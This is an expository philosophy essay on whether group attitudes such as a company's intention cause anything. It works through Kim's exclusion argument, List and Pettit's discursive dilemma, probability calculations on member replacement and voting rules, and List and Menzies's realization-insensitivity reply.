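# Member substitution and the realization-insensitivity of group attitudes

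## What is a group attitude, and why doubt that it causes anything?

A group attitude is a judgment, belief, goal or intention that people ascribe to a group as a whole, as when a newspaper reports that a company intends to close one of its plants. People, including lawyers and many social scientists, also ascribe attitudes to courts, churches and states. Philosophers disagree about whether such attitudes cause anything. If the plant closes, the company's intention may have caused the closure. Or the directors, managers and workers may have caused it together, and "the company's intention" may be only a short way of talking about them.

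Suppose a board of ten votes in March, seven to three, to close a plant in December. Over the summer five directors leave, four of whom had voted for closure, and four of the five newcomers think the closure is a mistake. A secret poll of the board in December would go six to four against closure, but the board never votes on it again. The managers go on negotiating redundancy terms, the purchasing office lets its supply contracts run out, and the plant shuts on schedule. It is natural to say that the company had the same intention from March to December, even though half its board was new by the end. This kind of change, in which some members are replaced but the group's organisation stays the same, is called a member substitution here.

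When people blame a group, they often assume that its attitudes survive changes in membership. Christian List, in *Do group agents have free will?* (2023), gives the example of Exxon, which made accurate climate predictions in the 1970s and 1980s and then publicly disparaged such science for decades. Its managers and employees have changed since then, but intuitively this does not absolve the corporation. However, responsibility seems to require control, and Szigeti, in *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control*, argues that non-causal control is no basis for responsibility. If a company's attitudes cause nothing, it is hard to see what the company itself, as distinct from its people, could be guilty of.

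### Group agents

In 1975, Anthony Quinton thought all talk of group minds was metaphor. In his view, to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most industrial workers are. List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014), accepts this for what he calls aggregate attitudes, the kind that opinion polls measure. He distinguishes these from common attitudes, which every member holds while aware that the others hold them too. A banknote keeps its value because of attitudes like these. The company's intention in December is what List calls a corporate attitude, one that the group holds as an agent. It neither summarizes what the directors want nor is shared by all of them, since most would rather keep the plant open.

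A group agent is an organised group that forms representations and goals and acts on them with reasonable consistency. List bases this on a general account of agency, on which an agent is any system that has goals and beliefs about its environment, and can act on those goals in light of its beliefs. The account is deliberately minimal. Consciousness is not part of it, and a thermostat might count as a trivial case.

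The account explains group attitudes as the attitudes of group agents, and group agents as groups with attitudes. List avoids the apparent circularity by defining attitudes in terms of what they do. A belief is whichever state of the system represents its surroundings, and a goal is whichever state sets its target. The company's intention is then whatever state of the company directs its people and money towards closing the plant. On most days, that state would consist of a board minute, a line in the budget and employees who treat both as settled.

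Not every collection of people has such states. The crowd that happens to be on Times Square has none, and the best explanation of a stampede there is that many individuals ran. We presume that a human being is an agent and give up that presumption only in the face of severe and lasting irrationality, but List puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a group is an agent. If a board ordered the closure on Monday and new furnaces for the same plant on Tuesday, and went on like that for months, we would have little reason to speak of the company's intentions. List thinks social scientists have met the burden for firms and states, whose behavior economists and international relations scholars explain by treating them as agents. *Do group agents have free will?* also argues that we may provisionally take to be real whatever a science cannot do without in its explanations. That last step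 is contestable, since a philosopher who treats theories as mere instruments of prediction will not accept it.

### Realizers and supervenience

At any given time, a particular arrangement of people, opinions and procedures makes up the company's intention. This arrangement is called the intention's realizer. In March the realizer included ten named directors, a profile (the full list of the members' individual judgments at a time) of seven votes to three, and a majority rule. In December it included a different set of ten directors, a profile that leaned the other way, and the understanding that a resolution stands until the board rescinds it. Multiple realization means that one higher-level state can have many different lower-level arrangements as its realizers.

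The idea comes from the philosophy of mind. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), illustrate it with work by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded individual neurons in a brain region that encodes monkeys' plans to reach. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy compared with 12.5% by chance. Very different sequences of firing can produce the same average rate, so many different sequences can realize the same intention to reach for a piece of fruit. Philosophers of social science have made the same observation about revolutions, bureaucracies and churches.

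Supervenience is a form of dependence in which the higher level cannot differ without some difference at the lower level. *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a football club, which cannot become a golf club unless its members change some of their beliefs, their relations to one another, or something else about themselves. The dependence runs one way. If the company gives up its intention to close the plant, something must have changed among the people involved, but a good deal can change among them without the intention changing.

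When a group's attitude on a question changes, the underlying change in its members' attitudes may also concern a different question. In *Group Agency and Supervenience* (2006), List and Pettit use a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma to argue that a rational group's judgment on one proposition has to depend on its members' judgments across many propositions. So group attitudes depend on the members without matching the members' attitudes one for one. List compares this to the relation between mind and brain in non-reductive physicalism, which holds that mental properties supervene on physical ones and are not identical with them, but are still causes. The comparison is useful to List, but it also exposes group attitudes to the best-known objection to non-reductive physicalism.

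### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that nobody can hold all three of those views at once. In List and Menzies's version of his argument, we suppose that a mental property M (the monkey's intention) causes a piece of behaviour B (the reach), and derive a contradiction. The argument has four premises.

1. *Distinctness.* M is not identical with any physical property, because many different neural patterns can realize it.
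2. *Supervenience.* M supervenes on a physical property P, the neural pattern that realizes it on this occasion.
3. *Closure.* If a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a physical cause at that time. B therefore has a physical cause, and P is the obvious candidate.
4. *Exclusion.* If P is causally sufficient for B, no distinct property that supervenes on P causes B.

It follows that M does not cause B, which contradicts the supposition.

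This wording of closure is the one *Explaining Causal Closure* takes from Kim. It is slightly weaker than the argument requires, because if a physical cause only contributed to the reach, the intention could also contribute. Trenton Merricks, in a *Review of Kim*, gives the stronger version, on which every physical event has a complete and independent physical cause. Even this version allows a mental cause alongside the physical one, which the exclusion principle then rules out.

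Kim defended the exclusion principle on the grounds that an event with two separate sufficient causes is overdetermined, like the death of a man whom two marksmen hit at the same instant. He accepted that overdetermination happens, but thought it absurd that every intentional movement should be a case of it. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* objects that Kim repeatedly relied on overdetermination without a precise account of what it is. Kim also described the understanding of causation behind his argument as "perfectly intuitive". Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo tested this in three experiments on laypeople, reported in *Experiments on causal exclusion*, and found little support for it. The experiments do not refute Kim, because a principle can be true even if most people do not find it obvious, but they do mean that a defender of the principle has to argue for it.

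If the argument works, the intention can be a cause only if it is identical to the neural pattern, and multiple realization counts against that identity. If they are not identical, the intention is an epiphenomenon, meaning that it accompanies the neural activity but causes nothing.

### The argument applied to groups

Put "group attitude" for "mental state" and "members' attitudes" for "brain state", and the argument goes as follows.

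1. *Distinctness.* The company's intention to close the plant is not identical with any one arrangement of its members' attitudes.
2. *Supervenience.* The intention supervenes on the members' attitudes and actions.
3. *Individual-level closure.* Whenever something the group does has a cause at a given time, the attitudes and actions of its members at that time are causally sufficient for it.
4. *Exclusion.* If the members' attitudes and actions are causally sufficient for the closing of the plant, no distinct property that supervenes on them causes it.

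So the company's intention does not cause the plant to close. On this view, as *Do group agents have free will?* puts it, the individual members do "all the causal work".

The plant case supports distinctness, because in it one intention has two realizers. Quinton would have denied distinctness, which would protect the group attitude from exclusion, but only by making it nothing more than the members' attitudes. Supervenience is more open to doubt than it looks. In *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered*, Epstein argues that facts about individuals do not fix all the social facts, and that supervenience is true only if we weaken it until it amounts to physicalism.

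The main difference between the two arguments is in their closure premises. Physicalists have a general reason to believe Kim's premise, since they hold that nothing exists outside the physical world from which a rival cause could come. There is no such reason in the case of individuals. A flood at the plant, a burst boiler or a bad harvest changes what a company does, and none of these is anybody's attitude. The group version must therefore assume something narrower, that at the moment of acting the members' attitudes and actions are sufficient for what the group does. A company cannot sign a letter or lock a gate unless some person does it. This is the usual argument for the premise, but it shows only that individuals are necessary. Sufficiency also requires the locks and the contracts, the bank that honours the signature, and perhaps the court that would enforce the resolution.

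If a critic of group attitudes adds all of that to the base, the base includes much of the physical world, and closure is secure again because it has become Kim's own premise. But together with the exclusion principle, Kim's premise also rules out the directors' intentions as causes and leaves only their neurons. A critic who holds that individuals are the real causes has to explain why the argument should stop at them. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar regress among explanations: if smaller parts always explain better, social scientists should give up individuals for cells, and cells for chemistry.

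List concedes in a note that the relation between mind and brain differs from that between group and individual in another way. Mind and brain are clearly two levels of description, whereas groups and individuals are both agents and can be parties to the same lawsuit. He suggests treating a company as a closed box when asking how it deals with others, and looking inside when asking how it works internally.

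None of this resolves the group version of the problem. It seems plausible that what the directors, managers and workers thought and did in December, given the contracts and machinery around them, was enough to shut the plant. If so, and if the exclusion principle is true, the company's intention contributed nothing to the closure. Faller (2023), in *Are There Really Social Causes?*, discusses another ground for doubt. Having a social property typically depends on the surrounding society, which makes it puzzling how such a property could contribute anything causal of its own. Faller thinks the puzzle has a solution.

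### Methodological individualism

The group version resembles an older doctrine in the social sciences, methodological individualism, which holds that social scientists should explain social phenomena by the actions, beliefs and desires of individuals. Van Bouwel, in *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism Debate* (2024), traces it to the economist Carl Menger in the 1870s and to the sociologist Max Weber, and places Émile Durkheim, who insisted that the cause of a social fact lies in earlier social facts, on the other side. In the 1950s John Watkins, a student of Karl Popper, called human dispositions a "natural stopping-place" for explanation because everybody finds them familiar. Their familiarity may be a good reason for a historian to stop there, but it doesn't show that causation stops there too. By 1989 Jon Elster was calling the doctrine "trivially true".

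Methodological individualism can look trivial because it is easily confused with the claim that groups consist only of individuals. In 1952 Watkins himself derived the doctrine from the truism that people create all social phenomena, then withdrew the derivation later that year. Van Bouwel calls this kind of inference, from what society is made of to how one must explain it, the ontological fallacy. List and Pettit accept the claim about composition. List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, describes group agency as having "individualistic" foundations, and on their view a company consists only of its people and how they are organised. They reject the claim that only facts about individuals explain social phenomena. List and Spiekermann, in *Methodological individualism and holism in political science* (2013), also hold that political phenomena result from individual attitudes and behaviour,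 but that a description at the individual level can still miss what matters for explaining them. The exclusion argument threatens this position because it moves from composition to explanation without relying on the fallacy. If the members' attitudes make up the group's attitude and leave nothing for it to cause, an explanation that cites the group's attitude cites something with no effect.

List and his co-authors reply that a cause is what makes the difference to an effect, and that the company's intention made the difference here. Without the intention the plant would have stayed open, and with it the plant would have closed even under many other combinations of directors and opinions. List and Menzies call this last feature realization-insensitivity, and it is their reason for counting the intention as a cause in its own right.

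## How can different members, opinions and voting rules yield the same group judgment?

The company's intention can be realization-insensitive only if it has many possible realizers. Ten directors voting yes or no on a single question can produce 1,024 combinations of votes, or profiles, and 386 of these have the six or more yes votes needed to approve a closure. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns a profile into a group judgment. Majority rule yields the same judgment for all 386 profiles, including the seven-to-three vote in March.

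But groups rarely face one isolated question. A board that votes on closing a plant usually has views on whether the plant loses money and whether anyone would buy it. When questions depend on one another in this way, two groups can reach the same judgment by different rules, and a group can contradict itself even though none of its members does.

### The discursive dilemma

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) takes its main example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant breached it (q). Suppose the judges think as follows.

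| | p: valid contract? | q: breach? | p and q: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent. But if the court takes a majority vote on every question, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. This happens because Judges 1 and 2 believe there was a contract and Judges 1 and 3 believe there was a breach, but only Judge 1 believes both.

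Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit prefer "discursive dilemma", because any group that bases its decisions on reasons can run into it, including promotions committees, political parties and churches. Such a group can follow its members on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can stay consistent and sometimes overrule a majority. A group agent has to be reasonably consistent in acting on its judgments, so it cannot always follow the majority.

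### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit prove that replacing majority voting with any other rule from a very broad class would not solve the problem. They require each member's set of judgments, and the group's, to be complete, consistent and deductively closed. A complete set contains each proposition on the agenda or its negation, a consistent set never contains both, and a deductively closed set contains every proposition on the agenda that follows from the others in the set. They also place three conditions on the aggregation rule.

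- *Universal domain.* The rule works for every possible profile in which each member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Anonymity.* The group's judgments stay the same if the members trade judgments with one another.
- *Systematicity.* The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

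According to the theorem, no rule that meets these conditions always gives a group complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments if the group has at least two members and its agenda includes p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q".

For three members, the table of judges provides almost the whole proof. Universal domain requires the rule to handle this profile. Anonymity and systematicity together make the court's acceptance of a proposition depend only on how many judges support it, whoever they are and whatever the proposition is. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept the negation of "p and q", so the court must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, closure commits it to "p and q", and it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", which entails p, but it has not accepted p.

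Adding pairs of members, one who accepts both premises and one who accepts neither, extends the proof to larger odd groups. For even groups, List uses a profile in which "p and q" has as many supporters as its negation, so the group must accept both propositions or neither.

List and Pettit call universal domain "scarcely contestable" and find anonymity compelling, but they concede that systematicity is more controversial. Real groups can reach consistent judgments because they give up at least one of the requirements. Majority voting is consistent if the members can be lined up from left to right so that the supporters of each proposition all stand on one side. If the group has an odd number of members, the middle member is in the majority on every question, so the group's judgments match that member's, which are consistent. A group may also let one person decide, which violates anonymity.

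Another option is to give up completeness and require more than a simple majority. With three questions on the agenda, a threshold of more than two thirds always prevents contradictions. For three judges this means unanimity, and the court in the table would then reach no judgment on any question. List and Pettit think most groups that worked this way could get nothing done.

### Premises, conclusions and straw votes

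The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity. The judges vote on whether there was a contract and whether there was a breach, and the court derives its verdict on liability from the results. In the example, the defendant is found liable. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each judge privately works out whether the defendant is liable, and the court counts only those votes. The defendant is then found not liable, and the court takes no position on the contract or the breach.

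Pettit and the legal scholar Bruce Chapman favour the premise-based procedure because it commits the group to public reasons for its decision. But it requires agreement about which questions are the premises. The law specifies these for the court, but a company board may have no comparable rule. As List and Pettit point out, one member's premise can be another's conclusion. For example, a director who is certain that the plant should stay open may infer that the pessimistic sales forecast is wrong.

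Their later book *Group Agency* (2011) also discusses a straw-vote procedure, which Champagne (2014) describes in a review as a feedback loop. The members vote provisionally, learn of any inconsistency in the results, and vote again. In the example, the judges could resolve the conflict by dropping the finding of a contract, dropping the finding of a breach, or accepting liability. The profile in the table does not determine which they choose, because that depends on how they react to learning of the conflict.

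Even without a second vote, the order of the questions can matter if earlier votes bind later ones. List and Pettit imagine a party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. In the court case, judges who vote on the contract and then on the breach must find the defendant liable, but if the same judges vote on the contract and then on liability, they must conclude that there was no breach.

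### Judgments depend on whole sets of judgments

Because of the dilemma, List and Pettit hold that a rational group's judgment on one proposition depends on its members' whole sets of judgments. In *Group Agency and Supervenience* they call this "setwise" rather than "proposition-wise" supervenience.

Suppose Judge 3 changes sides on both premises and now believes that there was a contract but no breach. Judge 1 still thinks the defendant is liable, and Judges 2 and 3 still do not. But a two-to-one majority now believes there was no breach, so a court that uses the premise-based procedure finds the defendant not liable. Someone who knew only each judge's opinion on liability could not tell the two cases apart.

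With more premises, the group can even accept a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise and so votes against buying the device, but every premise has a two-to-one majority. Under the premise-based procedure, the company therefore buys the device and the employees give up the pay rise.

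Group judgments depend on individual ones. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit cannot validly infer from this kind of dependence that group attitudes are irreducible and unpredictable. Champagne similarly asks how *Group Agency* can hold both that the individuals' contributions fix the group's attitudes and that talk of group agents is indispensable. The critics seem to be right about prediction, at least in small cases. Anyone who knows the judges' opinions on p and q and the premise-based procedure can easily work out the ruling.

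This does not affect the many-to-one relation, since a perfectly predictable rule can still give the same output for many inputs. But the individual contributions that fix the group's judgment must include more than the profile. The profile in the table yields liability under one procedure and no liability under another, so the realizer must also include which procedure the judges accept.

### The three-member case in full

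In a group of three, each member can accept both p and q, only p, only q, or neither, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles of consistent judgments.

Under premise-based majority voting, a three-member group accepts "p and q" when at least two members accept p and at least two accept q. The members can vote on p in eight ways, and four of these give p a majority (all three in favour, or any two of the three). The same holds for q, and each of the four ways for p can occur with each of the four for q, so 16 profiles lead the group to accept "p and q".

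Under conclusion-based voting, at least two members must accept both premises. All three do so in one profile. Exactly two do so in nine, since any of the three members can be the exception and can hold any of three other views. These 10 profiles are all among the 16.

The other six are the dilemma profiles. In each, one member accepts both premises, one accepts only p and one accepts only q, and there are six ways to assign these views to three people. If all 64 profiles are equally likely, the probability of a dilemma is 6/64, or about 9.4%. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002) gives the same figure for three people.

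Suppose one of the 16 groups, chosen at random, replaces a random member with a newcomer who is equally likely to hold any of the four views. The group then votes again on the premises. The probability that it still accepts both can be calculated one premise at a time.

1. Before the change, p has a majority in one of four equally likely ways. Suppose the third member leaves. (The other two cases are exactly alike.)
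2. In two of the four ways, both of the remaining members accept p, so p keeps its majority whatever the newcomer thinks.
3. In the other two, the remaining members disagree about p. The newcomer has the deciding vote, and p survives with probability 1/2.
4. On average p survives with probability (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/4 = 3/4.
5. The same is true of q. The votes on p and q are independent across the 16 groups, and so are the newcomer's two opinions, so both premises survive with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, or about 56%.

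The average hides large differences between groups.

| Members' views before the change | Number of profiles | Chance that the group still accepts both premises |
|---|---|---|
| All three accept both | 1 | 1 |
| Two accept both, one accepts only one premise | 6 | 2/3 |
| Two accept both, one accepts neither | 3 | 1/2 |
| One accepts both, one only p, one only q | 6 | 5/12 |

The dilemma groups are the most fragile, because each of their premises has a majority of one. A unanimous group can have any one member replaced without changing its judgment. On average, the chance that a group's judgment survives is 36/64 if one random member is replaced, 25/64 if two are replaced at once, and 16/64 if all three are, which is the chance that a group of three strangers would accept both premises.

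The chance of survival also depends on the rule.

| Rule | Profiles (of 64) that yield "p and q" | Chance that the judgment survives one random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based majority | 16 | 56% |
| Conclusion-based majority | 10 | 55% |
| Unanimity | 1 | 25% |
| One fixed seat (the chair) decides | 16 | 75% |

A group whose chair decides alone is the most stable of these, because in two cases out of three the person who leaves has no say. So a judgment can stay the same through most substitutions simply because the rule gives most members no influence.

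### Large groups

Mathematicians and computer scientists study a very similar problem under the name of noise stability, which concerns how often an election result changes when random errors alter some of the votes. Suppose a large group is evenly split, in the sense that each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. The group votes, replaces a random fraction d of its members with people whose opinions are just as random, and votes again. The probability that the majority verdict flips is then about

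arccos(1 − d)/π.

Peres (2004), in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, gives a short proof of this formula, which he traces to work by W. Sheppard in 1899. In his version, each vote flips with probability ε, and the formula is arccos(1 − 2ε)/π. A random newcomer disagrees with the departed member half the time, so replacing a fraction d of the members corresponds to ε = d/2.

The proof starts from the margin of victory before and after the change. In a large group, both margins approximately follow a bell curve. Their correlation is 1 − d, because the members who stay count in both votes and the newcomers' opinions are independent of those of the members they replace. The margins behave like the horizontal position of an arrow's tip before and after a turn. The arrow starts in a random direction and turns through the angle α whose cosine is 1 − d. The verdict flips if the tip crosses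 the vertical axis. This happens for starting directions that cover an angle of 2α out of a full circle of 2π, so the probability of a flip is α/π.

If the group replaces a tenth of its members, the verdict flips about 14% of the time. If it replaces half of them, the verdict flips a third of the time, and if it replaces everyone, half the time, as one would expect from two unrelated votes. The formula is for large groups, but it is close even for three people. With d = 1/3, it gives a 27% chance that a premise loses its majority, compared with the exact figure of 25% from the previous section. In a large group voting on two independent premises, both majorities survive the replacement of a tenth of the members about 73% of the time.

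In an evenly split group, replacing 1% of the members flips the verdict about 4.5% of the time, because such groups tend to produce close results. Among 10,000 such voters, the typical margin is only about a hundred votes. But if 60% of a large group is in favour and the newcomers are evenly split, replacing half the members still leaves about 55% in favour, so the verdict stays the same.

Independence is also a strong assumption. Heilman concedes in *Designing Stable Elections* that friends who read the same news tend to vote alike, and newcomers from the same pool as the people they replace will often share their opinions.

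Heilman also describes a theorem of Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz, which shows that majority voting is the most stable rule when votes change at random, among rules that give both sides an equal chance of winning and each voter only a small influence. Without these restrictions, the most stable rule would be one that always produces the same winner, whatever the votes. The restriction on influence excludes dictators. If a chair decides alone and the group replaces a tenth of its members, the verdict flips only 5% of the time, since the chair leaves with probability 1/10 and a successor disagrees with probability 1/2.

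Voting in two stages is less stable than a direct majority vote. Heilman compares a direct vote with a system of 51 equal states, in which each state decides by majority and the majority of states wins. When random errors change a very small share of the votes, the two-stage result is about 5.7 times as likely to flip as the direct one. In the American presidential election of 2000, 269 changed votes in Florida would have reversed the outcome, although the national margin was about half a million votes.

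### Changes of member, opinion and rule

A group's judgment can stay the same when its members, their opinions or its voting rule changes. These changes are distinct, though they often happen together. If a member leaves and the successor has exactly the same opinions, only the membership changes. The profile stays the same, and so does the group's judgment under any of these voting rules. The replacements in the calculations above changed both members and opinions. Opinions can also change when nobody leaves. If a random member of one of the 16 groups reverses one opinion, on p or on q, the group still accepts both premises half the time.

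Changing the voting rule leaves the members and their opinions the same. When the 16 groups switch from premise-based to conclusion-based voting, 10 of them (62.5%) still accept "p and q". This share falls sharply as groups grow. List calculates that, if members are equally likely to hold any of the four views, the probability of a dilemma rises from 9.4% with three members to about 21.6% with eleven and 24.9% with thirty-one. The chance that the group accepts both premises stays at 25%. So among groups that accept both premises, only about 14% of those with eleven members would accept the conclusion in a direct vote, and about 0.5% of those with thirty-one. This is because roughly a quarter of the members in a large group accept both premises, which is too few to win a vote on the conclusion.

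A large, evenly split group that uses the premise-based procedure and replaces a tenth of its members will keep its judgment about 73% of the time, but it will almost certainly lose that judgment if it switches to conclusion-based voting. Small differences in opinion can also determine whether the two procedures agree. If each member has a 55% chance of accepting both premises, a 20% chance of accepting only p, a 20% chance of accepting only q and a 5% chance of accepting neither, then by List's figures a group of 1,501 almost never faces a dilemma, so the two procedures almost always agree. If the chances are instead 33%, 33%, 33% and 1%, a group of 101 faces a dilemma more than 99% of the time.

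These figures are all for a group that votes again after each change. The board in the plant example did not vote again, so the company still intended to close the plant even when a majority of directors opposed it. But if the company had adopted a bylaw in the autumn requiring the board to reconfirm every closure before carrying it out, the same ten directors, with the same opinions, would have kept the plant open.

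## How does realization-insensitivity answer the exclusion argument?

The exclusion argument depends on its fourth premise, that a higher-level state does not cause an effect for which its realizer is already sufficient. List and Menzies reply that a factor can be sufficient for an effect without being its cause. They also argue that exclusion can work in the opposite direction, so that the higher-level state is a cause and its exact realizer is not. Their paper is about minds and brains, but they say its conclusions apply more generally.

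### Proportionality

The answer begins with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon trained to peck at red objects and nothing else sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's crimson color was sufficient for the peck, and its redness supervenes on that color, so by the exclusion principle its redness did not cause the peck. Yablo thinks this is wrong, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target, and naming crimson as the cause suggests that it would not. He holds that a cause must be proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes enough detail to account for the effect and no more.

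List and Menzies also give the example of a drug that cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more and at no lower dose. A patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. The cause of the recovery was a dose of at least 150 mg. "A dose above 50 mg" is not specific enough to be the cause, since 100 mg would have failed, and "a dose of exactly 150 mg" is too specific, since 200 mg would have worked.

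Yablo's version of the requirement treats a mental state and its neural realizer like red and crimson, where nothing in any possible world could be crimson without being red. Many physicalists think the mind's dependence on the brain is weaker than this and holds only in worlds that resemble ours in certain ways, so List and Menzies restate the requirement without Yablo's assumption. Groups also need the weaker version, because seven votes out of ten amount to a decision only in a company with a suitable voting rule.

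### Two conditions for making a difference

On their account, the presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if two conditions hold.

1. In every relevantly similar situation in which F is present, G is present.
2. In every relevantly similar situation in which F is absent, G is absent.

The target's redness meets both conditions for causing the pigeon to peck, provided that the relevantly similar situations have the same training and experimental setting. Its being crimson fails the second condition, because the pigeon also pecks at other shades of red. Similarly, the monkey would not have reached for the fruit without the intention to do so. But without that exact sequence of neural firing, another sequence would probably have realized the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached. So the intention is a difference-making cause, even though it supervenes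 on neural firing that was sufficient for the reach. If causes are difference-makers, Kim's exclusion principle is therefore false.

List and Menzies think the reach is too different from standard cases of overdetermination, such as the death of a man whom two marksmen hit at once. Either marksman could have fired without the other, so we can ask what one bullet would have done alone, but we can't ask what the neural pattern would have done without the intention it realizes.

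Kim has a better reply. By "cause" he means something that generates or produces its effect, which he regards as a stronger relation than counterfactual dependence. He takes the idea from Elizabeth Anscombe, but List and Menzies point out that she treats production as primitive and that neither she nor Kim explains it. They consider one possible explanation, from James Woodward, on which c produces e if e would follow c under a wide range of background conditions. On this account, a man's contraceptive pills would produce his not getting pregnant, because he will not get pregnant under any conditions, even though the pills are not the reason.

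This counterexample refutes one definition of production, and a better definition may exist. List and Menzies also argue that scientists use the difference-making notion of causation, since randomized experiments look for difference-makers and anyone who wants to control an outcome needs to find one. This seems right about scientific practice, but someone who is sure that causes must produce their effects could agree and still side with Kim.

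### Closest worlds

List and Menzies make "relevantly similar" more precise with David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. Lewis arranges possible worlds in nested spheres around the actual world, with the most similar worlds in the smallest sphere. To evaluate "if F were present, G would be present", we find the smallest sphere that contains a world where F is present. The counterfactual is true if G is present in all the F-worlds in that sphere, which are the closest F-worlds.

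Lewis assumes that the smallest sphere contains only the actual world, since no other world is as similar to it as it is to itself. List and Menzies reject this assumption, called strong centring, in favour of weak centring, which allows the smallest sphere to contain other worlds as well.

The patient who took 150 mg shows why the innermost sphere needs to contain more than the actual world. Under strong centring, the closest world in which the patient took more than 50 mg is the actual one, where the patient recovered, so "a dose above 50 mg" would pass the first condition. It would also pass the second, since nobody recovers on 50 mg or less, and would therefore count as a difference-making cause. If the innermost sphere also contains worlds in which the patient took 100 mg and did not recover, "a dose above 50 mg" fails the first condition, as it should.

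They also have reasons that do not depend on their theory of causation. Lewis warned that some similarities are irrelevant when we evaluate counterfactuals, and a world that differs from ours only in such respects seems to belong in the innermost sphere. Strong centring also has an odd effect on reasoning. The conditional "if I stirred sugar into my tea, it would taste sweet" does not imply that the tea would taste sweet if I stirred in sugar and castor oil. Under strong centring, however, the inference becomes valid whenever I actually add both. We use such conditionals to decide what to do before we know which antecedents will be true, so whether the inference is good should not depend on which ones turn out to be true.

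### The revised exclusion principle

Kim's principle mentions causal sufficiency. List and Menzies replace this with difference-making and get a principle that their own examples do not refute. *If F\* is distinct from F and supervenes on it, F and F\* are not both difference-making causes of G.*

The exclusion principle is symmetrical. If the realizer is a difference-making cause, the higher-level state is not, which List and Menzies call upward exclusion. In downward exclusion, the higher-level state is a difference-making cause and its realizer is not. Most discussions of Kim's argument consider only upward exclusion.

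But the revised principle is not always true. Let M be a higher-level state, such as a group's attitude, let N be its realizer on this occasion, and let B be the behaviour to be explained. According to List and Menzies's compatibility result, M and N are both difference-making causes of B if and only if three conditions hold:

- (i) B is present in all the closest worlds with M.
- (ii) B is absent in all the closest worlds without M.
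- (iii) B is absent in all those closest worlds without N that still have M.

The first two conditions are equivalent to M being a difference-making cause. We can see why only the third has to be added by assuming the first two hold and checking whether N is also a difference-making cause.

N always meets the first condition for making a difference. The actual world contains both N and M, so the closest worlds with N and the closest worlds with M are all in the innermost sphere. Every world with N also has M, and every world in that sphere with M has B, so the closest worlds with N all have B.

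The second condition concerns the closest worlds without N, some of which may also lack M. Every world without M is also without N, so no world without M is closer than these. Any of them that lack M are therefore among the closest worlds without M, and B is absent from them by (ii). In the others, M has a different realizer, and N is a difference-making cause if and only if B is absent from all of those worlds.

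List and Menzies use this last distinction to define two kinds of causal relation. Suppose M is a difference-making cause of B, and N is M's realizer. The relation between M and B is *realization-sensitive* if, among the closest worlds without N, B is absent from all those that have M. It is *realization-insensitive* if B is present in some of them. So a higher-level cause excludes its realizer as a difference-making cause if and only if the higher-level relation is realization-insensitive.

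Kim held that a higher-level property gets its causal powers from whatever realizes it. In a case of downward exclusion, the higher-level property is a difference-making cause and the realizer is not, so the higher-level property cannot inherit its difference-making from the realizer.

### A court that divides five to four

Suppose nine judges vote on whether a builder is liable for a collapsed wall. Judges 1 to 5 vote yes and Judges 6 to 9 vote no. The court finds the builder liable, its clerk issues an order, and the builder pays damages. M is the court's finding, B is the payment, and N is the exact profile of votes together with the judges' acceptance of majority rule. Under majority rule, 256 of the 512 possible profiles lead to a finding of liability, so the finding has 256 possible realizers.

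To decide which worlds are close, we hold the law, the facts of the case and the voting rule fixed, and count a world as closer the fewer votes it changes. The innermost sphere then contains the worlds where every vote is the same as in ours and only details like the clerk's handwriting differ.

The finding is a difference-making cause of the payment. In every world in the innermost sphere, the court finds the builder liable and the builder pays. The closest worlds without the finding are those in which one of Judges 1 to 5 votes the other way. In those worlds, the builder wins five to four and pays nothing.

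The exact profile of votes is not a difference-making cause of the payment. A single vote can change in nine ways. In five of them, a majority judge switches sides and the builder pays nothing. In the other four, a dissenter joins the majority, so the court still finds the builder liable, now by six to three, and the builder still pays. So it is false that there would have been no payment without this exact profile, and this is a case of downward exclusion.

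If the vote had been nine to nil, changing any one vote would have left a majority of eight to one, and the builder would still have paid. At least five judges would have had to switch to remove the finding, and the builder would have paid nothing whichever of the 126 possible groups of five switched. A unanimous finding is therefore a difference-making cause as well.

We can compare the finding with a single judge's vote. In the five-to-four case, if Judge 1 had voted no and the others had voted as they did, the builder would have paid nothing. Judge 1's vote was therefore a difference-making cause of the payment, as were the votes of Judges 2 to 5. In the nine-to-nil case, no single vote was a difference-making cause of the payment.

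This is consistent with downward exclusion, because the theorem excludes only a realizer that is sufficient for the finding. Judge 1's vote is not sufficient, since 93 of the 256 profiles in which Judge 1 votes yes lead to a ruling for the builder. In the five-to-four case, the court's finding and five individual votes were all difference-making causes, so the theorem does not show that the court caused the payment and no individual did.

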